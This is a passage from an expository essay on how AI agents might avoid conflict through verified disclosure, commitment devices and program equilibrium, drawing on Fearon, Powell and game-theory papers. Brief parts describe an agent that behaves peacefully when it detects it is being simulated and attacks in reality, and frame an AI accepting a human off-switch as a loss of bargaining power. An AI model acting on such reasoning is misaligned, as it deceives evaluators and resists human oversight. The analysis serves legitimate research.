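4. If one agent has chosen some other device, its opponent's device tells it nothing and takes whatever action holds it to the lowest payoff.

In the example, B must commit to giving A 80 units if A is strong and 20 if it is weak, and to leaving the weak point alone. A must commit to disclosing everything and accepting its share if B has made these commitments, and to withholding its information and fighting if B has not. The agents then never fight. A's average rises from 30 units to 50. B averages 50 either way, so a slightly smaller share for A would leave both better off.

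DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium. The outcome must be achievable and must give each agent, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the other agent punished it as harshly as possible while keeping its own information secret. At least one efficient outcome always meets these conditions. An agent gains nothing by choosing a different device, because the other agent would then punish it and withhold information.

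In the previous section, a strong A and a weak A had to get the same share, and no share could guarantee peace if fighting cost each agent less than 15 units. The theorem removes this obstacle because verified disclosure lets the shares differ. If fighting costs each agent 10 units, a strong A prefers a share of 80 to the 70 it expects from a fight, and B prefers the remaining 20 to the 10 it expects.

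The assumptions are demanding:

- The agents share a prior, which only a full standard guarantees.
- Each can prove its exact situation, and neither can produce false proof.
- Each can condition its own commitment on the other's, and both can rely on the devices to do what they were built to do.
- They have a source of randomness that both trust, in case the settlement involves a lottery.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Many settlements also qualify under the theorem, so agents could still choose devices built for different ones. A standard with a bargaining rule would help.

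### Letting copies do the inspecting

B has to examine A's device to trust it, but A's code may contain the information that A wants to protect until there is a deal. A could keep the code for its strategy separate from its private information and show B only the strategy code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also propose having each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside. They work out what the commitment devices would do and report only that. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

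In the example, the box might report only that A gets 80 units. B could infer that A is strong, but it wouldn't learn where the weak point is.

Hardware for such a box partly exists. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that agents in such environments could inspect secrets and then provably forget them. They illustrate this, without a formal model, with two countries whose generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget it so that neither can use it in a surprise attack. They report that running AI models in a sealed environment on recent Nvidia chips reduces performance by at most 7%. But they note that researchers have shown ways to extract secrets from such hardware,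 for example by observing its timing and patterns of memory access.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to an inventor who has to show an investor an idea before being paid for it. Agents acting for the two sides meet in a sealed environment, which releases the idea and the payment if both accept and deletes the session if either doesn't. Because the companies that run the hardware might collude to steal the idea, several of them each hold an encrypted part of it. The idea is then safe only up to a certain value, which depends on how many companies would have to collude, how likely they are to be caught and what penalty they would face. Military secrets could easily be worth more than that, and a company that helped the winning side might never be punished.

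### What a shared procedure leaves unproved

A shared procedure can give agents a common format for disclosure, so B can read what A offers as proof. It can also fix how B responds, including what share goes with each level of strength and what B should conclude from silence. Separately developed agents may lack both the format and the agreed response. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Developers could do this by adopting a common standard.

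But the procedure doesn't prove A's claims about its code, capabilities or weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves). Researchers have been working on several parts of this problem.

**Which model is running.** *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a full cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The paper proposes a method that needs less computation and checks samples of the model's internal calculations. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, the method detected several natural ways of faking these calculations. This is encouraging, though a hostile state could put more effort into evading detection.

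*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to audit how a model was trained without publishing the model. The developer records digital fingerprints of the model's state during training. An auditor's program in a sealed environment then loads one block of the training run, checks it against the fingerprints, and repeats the calculation to see whether the results agree within a set tolerance.

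*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating a small section of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust. It estimates that developing this method could take one to six years. It warns that the sides would probably struggle to trust existing chips, and that it may be impossible to know whether the training record they were shown is the only one that could have produced the model.

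*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tests of a model's capabilities in which the tester never sees the model's weights, the developer never sees the questions, and both learn only the result. A prototype already exists. These tests fit the unravelling argument well, because a strong A wants to do well and a weak A can't fake a high score.

All three approaches prove something about a system an agent has submitted for checking, but they don't show what else its owner has. This does little harm when A wants to prove its strength, since A can choose what to show. It is a bigger problem for B's promise not to attack A's weak point, because B could keep that promise in the system A inspected and attack from another.

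### Early systems and limits on computation

Clifton gives reasons why even very capable AI agents might not disclose enough to avoid a fight. Agents that can't yet inspect each other might be able to design more transparent successors, but this could take long enough to put them at a serious disadvantage against a rival that skipped the work. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves. In that case, a standard that relies on inspection would take effect too early to work.

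The remaining reason, which may apply however advanced the agents are, is that an agent's willingness to fight could depend on too many details for anyone to summarise. The only way to discover it might be to simulate what the agent would do in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. A copy in a secure box would have to run the same simulations.

Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse. If agents become somewhat better at making credible commitments, for instance, they may be tempted to commit to more threats, and carrying out those threats could do more damage than the better disclosure prevents.

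### When better information makes matters worse

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that gives advice in a contest between a defender and an attacker. Their main theorem, published in October 2026, says that an AI can't do all of the following in a broad class of contests where one side's gain is the other's loss:

- always tell the defender enough to work out its best strategy;
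- in at least one case, leave the attacker unable to work out its own;
- give the same advice to both, because it can't tell them apart.

The reason is that an attacker's best strategy may be hard to compute from scratch but is much easier to compute once the attacker knows the defender's strategy. The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can. The help that disclosure can give an attacker counts against a standard that makes agents publish their defences for anyone to read, but it doesn't rule out disclosure between two identified agents.

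Selective disclosure can sometimes avoid the problem. One of the paper's examples has four equally likely situations. Knowing which one holds helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. Revealing everything gives the defender an average payoff of one half, the same as revealing nothing. Revealing only the two situations that help the defender raises it to three quarters.

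In another of their examples, unravelling does harm. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses how hard to attack. The table shows what each side gets from each choice.

| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets against a strong defender | Attacker gets against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
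| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak, a minor attack is its best choice on average, and the defender gets 2. An AI that knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and wants to help will disclose when the defender is strong, and the attacker will stay away. The AI's silence therefore reveals that the defender is weak, which leads to a major attack. The defender averages (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI. In a related example, Mattsson and colleagues show that even private advice can hurt a defender, because an attacker who knows the defender is well informed changes its plans.

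The defender would do better to commit to silence before learning its type. Under causal or evidential decision theory, a strong defender discloses, because disclosing gets it 3 instead of 2. An updateless defender compares whole policies and stays silent, because silence averages 2 and disclosure averages −3.5. This helps only if the attacker knows that the defender follows this policy. Otherwise, the attacker will still take silence as a sign of weakness.

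Both sides can do better with conditional disclosure. Suppose the attacker commits to leaving a strong defender alone and making only a minor attack on a weak one. The defender can then disclose its type safely and averages 2.5, while the attacker averages 2 instead of the 1.5 it gets when the defender stays silent. But the attacker has to keep this commitment after learning that the defender is weak, when it could get 3 from a major attack instead of 2 from a minor one.

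## Checking for incentives to strike first or break a deal

Suppose A and B have disclosed everything that matters. They agree on who would probably win a fight and how much damage it would do, and each knows that the other follows causal decision theory. They may still fight if one of them would gain by breaking any deal they made. Fearon stressed that two sides can understand each other's motives perfectly and still have good reason not to rely on each other's promises.

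### When attacking first improves the odds

Fearon compared the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot first.

Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s A's chance of winning if B attacks first. As before, the good has size 1, x is A's share, and fighting costs the agents c_A and c_B.

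1. A keeps the peace only if its share is worth more than a surprise attack, so x > p_f − c_A.
2. B wins with probability 1 − p_s if it attacks first. It keeps the peace only if 1 − x > 1 − p_s − c_B, which means x < p_s + c_B.
3. No share satisfies both conditions if p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Peace therefore can't enforce itself when the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two costs combined. In the running example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. The advantage is 75 − 25 = 50 units and the combined costs are 40. Each agent expects 75 − 20 = 55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 55 of the 100 units to stay peaceful. If they split the capacity evenly, their choices lead to these payoffs:

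| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 50 each | A gets 5, B gets 55 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 55, B gets 5 | 30 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier choice between keeping an agreement and seizing capacity. Attacking gets A 5 units more if B keeps the peace and 25 more if B attacks, so two causal agents both attack and end up with 30 each instead of 50. Changing the split doesn't help, because any units given to one agent to make it less tempted to attack are taken from the other, which becomes more tempted.

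The agents also can't rely on future dealings. Strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other side cheats and then retaliates, work only if the victim survives to retaliate. Fearon pointed out that if one gunslinger shoots another in the back, the victim can't retaliate, however much both care about the future.

If the advantage is smaller and the first attacker wins 65% of the time, a lone attacker gets 45 and its victim gets 15. Neither agent now wants to attack a peaceful opponent, and each does better by attacking only if it thinks the other's chance of attacking is above one in four. Fearon thought that two states could easily settle such a problem by talking. A standard could also settle it by requiring agents to keep the peace whenever peace is self-enforcing, provided that each agent can verify that the other has adopted the standard. A standard that only named causal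 decision theory wouldn't be enough, since an agent following that theory keeps the peace if it expects peace and attacks if it expects an attack.

Some advantages of attacking don't create a commitment problem. If attacking first reduces an agent's losses from fighting but leaves the odds even, the agent can expect at most 50 from attacking. An even split already gives it that much, so it has no reason to attack. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely can encourage peace, because a side that cares about survival above all then has more to fear from fighting.

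Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages worsen other causes of war by narrowing the range of stable deals. At 65%, for example, each agent needs 45 units, so only splits that give A between 45 and 55 are stable. A small mistake about the other side's costs could then lead an agent to demand a split outside this range.

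### When one side is growing stronger

Fearon thought preventive war, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows too strong, was more common. His model has infinitely many periods. In each one, A takes a share of the good, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a fight keeps the whole good from then on. The agents discount payoffs by a factor of δ per period, where δ is between 0 and 1, so receiving the whole good in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ). A's chance of winning a fight is p_1 in the first period and a higher p_2 in every later one.

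1. After the shift, B expects (1 − p_2)/(1 − δ) − c_B from fighting. A takes as much as it can without making B fight, which is p_2 + c_B(1 − δ) in each period.
2. Before the shift, the most A can do for B is let it have the whole good for one period. Counting what A will leave it later, B can get at most 1 + δ(1 − p_2 − c_B(1 − δ))/(1 − δ) by waiting.
3. B expects (1 − p_1)/(1 − δ) − c_B from attacking immediately.
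4. Attacking is better than waiting when δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)².

In the next example, the agents dispute 100 units of computing capacity in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. A fight reduces each agent's payoff once by 200, which is a fifth of the prize, as before. A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 200 = 300. Once A is stronger, B expects 0.2 × 1,000 − 200 = 0 from fighting, so A can take all 100 units in every period without B resisting. B can therefore get at most 100 by waiting, so it attacks now. In the formula, with the good rescaled to size 1 and B's cost to 2, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.02.

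A also expects only 300 from this fight. Any constant split that gave A between 30 and 70 units in each period would be worth more than 300 to each agent. A would promise such a split in the first period, but it would gain by breaking the promise in the second.

B, the declining side, attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, as Fearon put it. A wouldn't need to attack B later, because B would give in. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon didn't think this fear alone produced the First World War, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

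B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight unless it kept 35 units in every period, A would agree, because A would keep 65 units a period and a fight after the shift would be worth the equivalent of only 60. The 35 units a period are worth 350 to B in total, so B wouldn't need to attack. But if A ignored the threat and took 95 units, a causal B would keep the remaining 5 instead of starting a fight worth nothing to it.

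Patience makes preventive war more likely in this model, because an agent that cares about the distant future has more to lose from accepting a permanently weaker position. With a discount factor of 0.6, δp_2 − p_1 is negative, so B never attacks, however little it would lose by fighting.

The speed of the shift also matters. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% in steps of five percentage points a period, A could give B 75 units in the first period, then 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50, and nothing after that. These transfers are worth exactly 300 to B, and at each step B does no better by fighting. A can therefore keep the peace with transfers that it has no reason to withhold when they are due, because B is still strong enough to punish it for doing so.

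A may even want to limit its own growth. Suppose it could hold its chance of winning to 57% in a way that B could check. It would then have to leave B 23 units a period after the shift. If A also gave B 93 units in the first period, B's total would be 300, and A would get 700 instead of the 300 it expects from a fight. Fearon saw something similar in older European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

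### When the disputed good is a source of power

A concession can shift the balance of power if the parties are disputing something that makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Fearon argued that the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War, although both clearly wanted to avoid it.

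Computing capacity has the same property if an agent can use it to plan attacks or train better models. Suppose A holds 20 of the 100 units. A and B each have an even chance of winning all 100 in a fight, but each would lose the equivalent of 20 units by fighting. A expects 30 from fighting, so it won't settle for 20. Both agents would prefer a split of 40 units for A and 60 for B to a fight. But if 40 units would raise A's chance of winning to 80%, B could expect nothing from a later fight, and A could demand the rest. B can't count on keeping its 60 units, so it fights now for an expected 30.

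Fearon noted that this leads to war only under restrictive conditions. Even the smallest possible transfer has to change the odds sharply, since otherwise the parties could adjust the balance gradually through small trades. Agents can transfer computing capacity a few chips at a time, which seems to lower the risk. However, a small transfer could still change the odds sharply if it took an agent past a threshold, such as the amount needed to train a model that can break through the other side's defences. An assessor should therefore ask how much the next block of capacity would change each agent's military strength, as well as whether the agents can divide the capacity.

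Some deals about AI directly concern future power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the examples of an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that lets humans turn it off. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows a small shift in power. If the AI accepts the switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

### Powell's general account

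Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that first strikes, preventive wars and disputes over sources of power share a mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power can lead to war.

The first-strike example fits this account even though neither agent is growing. If A waits and B attacks first, A's chance of winning drops from 75% to 25%. That loss of 50 units is more than the 40 units the agents save by not fighting. In the preventive case, B gives up a fight worth 300 by waiting, but A can hand over only 100 before the balance shifts. A concession over computing capacity creates the same danger if the transfer itself changes the odds of winning a fight.

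Powell thought that researchers had relied too heavily on private information to explain war, since it often explains prolonged conflicts poorly. If two sides fight because they disagree about their strength, they should learn something about it as they fight, but a commitment problem can remain after they have learned everything. Powell also treated indivisible stakes as a form of commitment problem.

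He also described how war can break out without a shift in power, when deterring an attack costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A and B each have to spend 25 of their 50 units in every period on defences. Peace is then worth 250 to each. If the winner of a fight would no longer need defences, each can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 200 = 300 from fighting. Both would be better off if they agreed to stop spending on defences, but then each would have to trust the other not to attack. Rivals that have to guard constantly against cyberattacks could face this choice even if their relative strength never changed.

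### Why AI agents may be especially exposed

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts between AI and humanity. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly speed up their own improvement. He notes that sudden shifts have been dangerous between states too, as when Russia completed the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems are a more important source of danger than private information as one state approaches superintelligence.

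Only relative improvement matters between two AI agents. If both receive equally useful upgrades on the same day, the odds may not change. But if A's developer plans to release a much stronger version next month and B's developer has nothing comparable, B faces the choice in the preventive-war model. Shifts can also be abrupt, because an agent that gains hardware might be able to run more copies of itself almost immediately.

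Retraining makes promises harder to trust. A can sincerely agree to a split today, but its developer might replace it tomorrow with a version that has different goals or ignores the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents may earn little trust by default because their deployers can easily create or destroy them. It suggests giving agents ways to commit, but notes that such commitments may be credible only if humans can't intervene. That would give people a reason to hand more control to AI.

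*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models how humans decide whether to halt the development of more capable AI. They halt when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even if continuing on other terms would have benefited both sides. A binding promise about the later division would prevent this loss, but the promise would have to restrain a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. If the parties wait too long to agree, the stronger side can also dictate the terms. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans still have leverage. Two AI agents would have the same reason to agree on terms before either is upgraded.

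*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with powerful AI might reassure others that it won't overrun them. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for its models' behaviour. But training sometimes fails to produce the specified behaviour, and other countries would need a way to verify that behaviour. In the numerical example, A could save 400 units by limiting its rise to 57%, but only if B had good evidence of the limit before deciding whether to attack.

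### Laboratory experiments

Commitment problems and private information are hard to separate in historical wars, so *Rationalist Experiments on War*, by the political scientist Kai Quek (2015), uses laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred. Quek also found that Japan's decision-making before the Pacific War was consistent with these results. They give an assessor reason to doubt that better disclosure would prevent much conflict while a power shift is approaching.

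In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the same logic with 230 students in China. In each of 20 rounds, they matched a rising player with a declining one. The pair had 10 tokens to divide in each of two stages. The rising player proposed each division, and the declining player could accept it or fight for all 20 tokens, which cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

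Fighting early is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can give at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to give any in the second, so the theory predicts war every time. Abbink and colleagues compared this game with one that had a smaller power shift and one in which the computer enforced the rising player's promise about the second stage.

| Version | Prediction | Early fights |
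|---|---|---|
| Large shift, no binding promises | Always fight | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (declining player starts at 70%) | Never fight | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding promises | Never fight | 44.3% |

Both changes reduced fighting, but by much less than the theory predicts, partly because players didn't always use their ability to commit well. When the rising player made binding offers worth at least 11 tokens in total, 31.8% of declining players fought early, compared with 59.8% when the offers were worth less. Of these offers, 42.2% fell below the 11-token total.

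Without binding promises, rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. Those who reached the second stage offered an average of only 0.47 tokens, and their earlier announcements had no significant effect on declining players. Talking freely before each round and playing repeatedly with the same partner both reduced early fighting. These reductions don't contradict Fearon's point about gunslingers, because a player who lost in the laboratory came back for the next round. AI agents that could permanently disable each other would not have the reassurance of another round.

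The experiments support the mechanism, but they measure how people behave. Some students rejected small offers even when fighting lowered their expected earnings, perhaps because they cared about fairness. Others accepted 10 tokens when a fight was worth 11, perhaps to avoid the risk. Agents that strictly followed causal decision theory and cared only about their own expected share would do neither, so they could fight more often than the students when a large shift was coming.

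### What changes when both agents follow the same causal rule

Verifying that both agents follow causal decision theory doesn't solve any of these problems. In the first-strike example, A can read B's procedure and confirm that B will attack. In the power-shift example, B can run A's procedure with the next period's odds and see that A will take all 100 units, so better verification only makes B more certain that A will break its promise.

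Under an added bargaining rule, each agent should take 50 units, but a causal agent still compares 50 with the 55 it would get from a surprise attack. If the standard requires the agent to follow the bargaining rule anyway, it overrides causal decision theory where the two conflict. A full standard also includes a shared prior, but that doesn't help here because the agents in these examples already agree about the odds.

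In the first-strike example, a third party could remove the incentive to attack a peaceful opponent by fining every attacker more than 5 units. An agent that expected to be attacked would still attack unless the fine exceeded 25 units. Without an enforcer, the agents would need a decision procedure that leads them to keep an agreement even when they would gain by breaking it.

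## Choosing a decision procedure that keeps agreements

Whether a shared decision procedure solves a commitment problem depends on which procedure the agents share. The table shows what happens in each of the two main cases from the last section when both agents follow the same theory.

| Shared theory | Both tempted to strike first | One side about to grow stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both attack and expect 30 each | The declining side attacks, and both expect 300 |
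| Evidential | Peace, worth 50 each, if each thinks the other's choice is likely enough to match its own | The declining side attacks, and both expect 300 |
| Updateless | Peace, worth 50 each, on the same condition | Peace, worth 500 each under an even split, if the declining side can tell what policy the other follows |

### When both agents are tempted to strike first

In the first-strike example, two agents that split 100 units evenly and keep the peace get 50 each. An agent that attacks a peaceful opponent expects 55 and leaves its victim with 5. If both attack, as causal agents do, each expects 30.

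An evidential agent also considers what its own choice indicates about the other's. If A and B are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 50 each and 30 each, so A keeps the peace. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version that compares the players to two good students who get the same answer because they do the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality.

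A doesn't need to be certain that B's choice will match its own. If q is again the probability of a match, keeping the peace is worth 50q + 5(1 − q) to A and attacking is worth 30q + 55(1 − q). Peace is therefore better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation assumes that neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own. An evidential A that saw B stand down first would attack, as in the earlier example where the agents moved in turn.

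The agents must also face similar choices, though they needn't be equally strong or vulnerable. Suppose a fight costs A 10 units and B 30, and they use the rule of giving each side what it expects from a fight and then halving the rest, which gives A 60 units and B 40. Each would still gain 5 by attacking a peaceful opponent and lose 20 if both attacked, so both still need q above 5/7. If they split the capacity evenly instead, A needs q above 5/6, while B needs only 5/8. A suitable bargaining rule can therefore make it easier for unequal agents to cooperate through correlated reasoning.

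An updateless agent compares policies and reaches the same result.

### When one agent is about to grow stronger

In the power-shift example, each agent expects a total of 300 if B attacks before A grows stronger. If B waits and A honours an even split from then on, each gets 500. But after the shift, A could take all 100 units every period without a fight.

Suppose B has waited and the shift has happened. Honouring the split is then worth 500 to A, and taking everything is worth 1,000.

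1. A causal A takes everything, because restraint now can't affect B's earlier decision to wait.
2. An evidential A takes everything too. Its restraint might have been evidence that B had waited, but A already knows that B waited. B also has no similar choice left to make, so A's restraint doesn't indicate that B will show restraint in return.
3. B can work this out in advance, so it attacks before the shift.

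An evidential A might still hold back if it expected to be the declining side in later disputes with agents that reason as it does, because its restraint now would be evidence that they would show restraint towards it. But A gives up 500 by honouring the split, and in a later dispute of the same size, a trustworthy opponent would leave it only 200 better off, with 500 instead of the 300 it could get by attacking. A would have to expect at least three such disputes, and more if they were far in the future.

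Updateless decision theory handles the case differently, as the Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle shows. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading faces will give the traveller a lift only if the traveller will pay $1,000 on reaching town. Nobody can enforce the payment.

Once in town, a causal traveller would refuse to pay, because paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. An evidential traveller would also refuse, because they can already see that they are in town, so paying gives them no further evidence of rescue. The driver foresees this and leaves either traveller behind. An updateless traveller follows the policy that looked best in the desert. If they value survival at $1,000,000, a policy of paying is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a lift by more than 0.1 percentage points. The driver foresees that this traveller will pay,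 and so provides the lift.

A is in the traveller's position, and leaving B its share is like paying the driver. But A gains much less relative to what it gives up than the traveller does, so B has to be a better judge of A's policy. If A honours the split, it gains 200 when B waits instead of fighting immediately. If A plans to take everything, it gains 650 when B waits, because it gets 50 units in the first period and 100 in each later one, worth 950 in total. Honouring the split is therefore the better policy only if it makes B at least 3.25 times as likely to wait. If B always waits for an agent that will honour the split, it must wrongly wait for fewer than 31% of agents that won't.

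If B can't tell these policies apart at all, even an updateless A will plan to take everything. B therefore needs evidence of A's policy as well as its decision theory. B will accept an even split if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that A will honour it. A can make up for some of B's doubt by offering more. If it offers B 60 units a period, B needs only 44% confidence, and A still gets 400 instead of 300.

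If B is certain to detect A's policy, updateless decision theory has A leave B slightly more than 30 units a period, just enough to stop B attacking. B could respond with a policy of attacking unless it gets more, and the two could then make incompatible demands. Adding a bargaining rule to the standard would settle how much each gets.

### Agents that read each other's code

Agents may be able to learn each other's policies by reading each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the first-strike case, both players could submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

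Two copies of this program keep the peace, and each side gets 50. If one side submits a different program, the other side's copy attacks, and the deviating side can expect at most 30. The text of A's program affects what B's program does, so even a developer who accepts causal decision theory has reason to submit this program.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game, programs like this can support every outcome that the players can reach by independent choices and that gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can secure if the other players try to minimize its payoff. In the first-strike example, each agent's threat point is 30.

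The test for identical code can make agents fight merely because they have different values. Suppose A works for a hospital and B for a shipping company, and each agent's file includes its employer's goals. The files differ, so the agents attack each other even though they follow the same rule and both prefer peace. Tennenholtz's program avoids this because its text contains only instructions, including those for each role, so players with different goals can submit the same text. A standard could likewise keep the decision procedure in a separate module and have agents compare only that module. Each agent would then have to check that the module really controls the other's behaviour.

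Trivial differences can also make the test fail. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which changes a program's text but not what it does. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of programs using this test would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. Two versions of the same standard could become such cliques unless each explicitly recognised the other.

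### Cooperation through proofs

Barasz and colleagues replace the test with a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

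In the first-strike case, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let the statement be "both agents keep the peace".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot could find proof that the other would keep the peace, and so would keep the peace itself.
3. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code. It can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. Each FairBot finds the proof and keeps the peace.

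FairBots can cooperate even if their developers wrote them in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different formal systems. As long as its formal system proves only true statements, a FairBot never keeps the peace with an agent that attacks it. The result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, confirms that the two programs don't need the same limit.

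The same reasoning can also lead to war because, as Oesterheld points out, it doesn't depend on which action is good. If two programs each attack when they can prove the other will attack, and otherwise keep the peace, both will find the proof and attack.

The outcome also depends on what an agent does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved an open problem about what happens when a FairBot-like program meets one that keeps the peace unless it can prove that its opponent will attack. Swapping the two actions everywhere in one program produces the other, so if both have the same limit on proof length, they must choose opposite actions. The FairBot-like program never keeps the peace with an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks. In the first-strike example, it gets 55 and the more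 trusting program gets 5. Results like this support the warning in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) that even single games between agents that read each other's code have counterintuitive outcomes.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this defection by comparing unconditional cooperators to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for causing only mild symptoms. Someone assessing a standard for its effect on peace might well prefer FairBot, since PrudentBot would attack a peaceful agent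 that could not retaliate.

Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" when asked whether their results mean that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The agents need perfectly reliable copies of each other's code, and finding the proofs could take an impractical amount of computation. They also note that in games with several cooperative outcomes, these programs don't determine which one the agents should choose.

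### Cooperation through simulation

Proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of proving what the opponent will do. With a small probability, the program keeps the peace without checking. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent facing this same program and copies what the opponent does in the simulation.

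Without the small probability of cooperating immediately, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If that probability is 5%, the chain of nested simulations continues for an average of 19 steps before one program keeps the peace without simulating the other. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both agents keep the peace. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

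Against an agent that always attacks, the program does slightly worse than it would by always attacking back. In the first-strike example, it keeps the peace 5% of the time and averages 28.75 instead of 30. The attacker averages 31.25, less than the 50 it could have had by keeping the peace. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other, so a standard might not have to require a single method.

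The original method can fail with three or more agents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that a program that simulates two others starts nearly two new simulations at each step, so the number can grow without limit. The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then achieve any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than it could secure if the others acted against it. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

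Simulation also works only if an agent behaves the same in a simulation as in a real dispute. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed can't tell when they are being simulated. An AI agent that could tell might keep the peace in the simulation and then attack in the real dispute.

### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) analyzes what players could achieve with any kind of conditional commitment, including contracts and instructions to lawyers as well as programs. In its model, each player chooses a commitment device that selects an action based on the other player's device. The device can't respond directly to the other player's action, because that could lead to contradictions. For example, if two shops each promised to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices would satisfy both promises.

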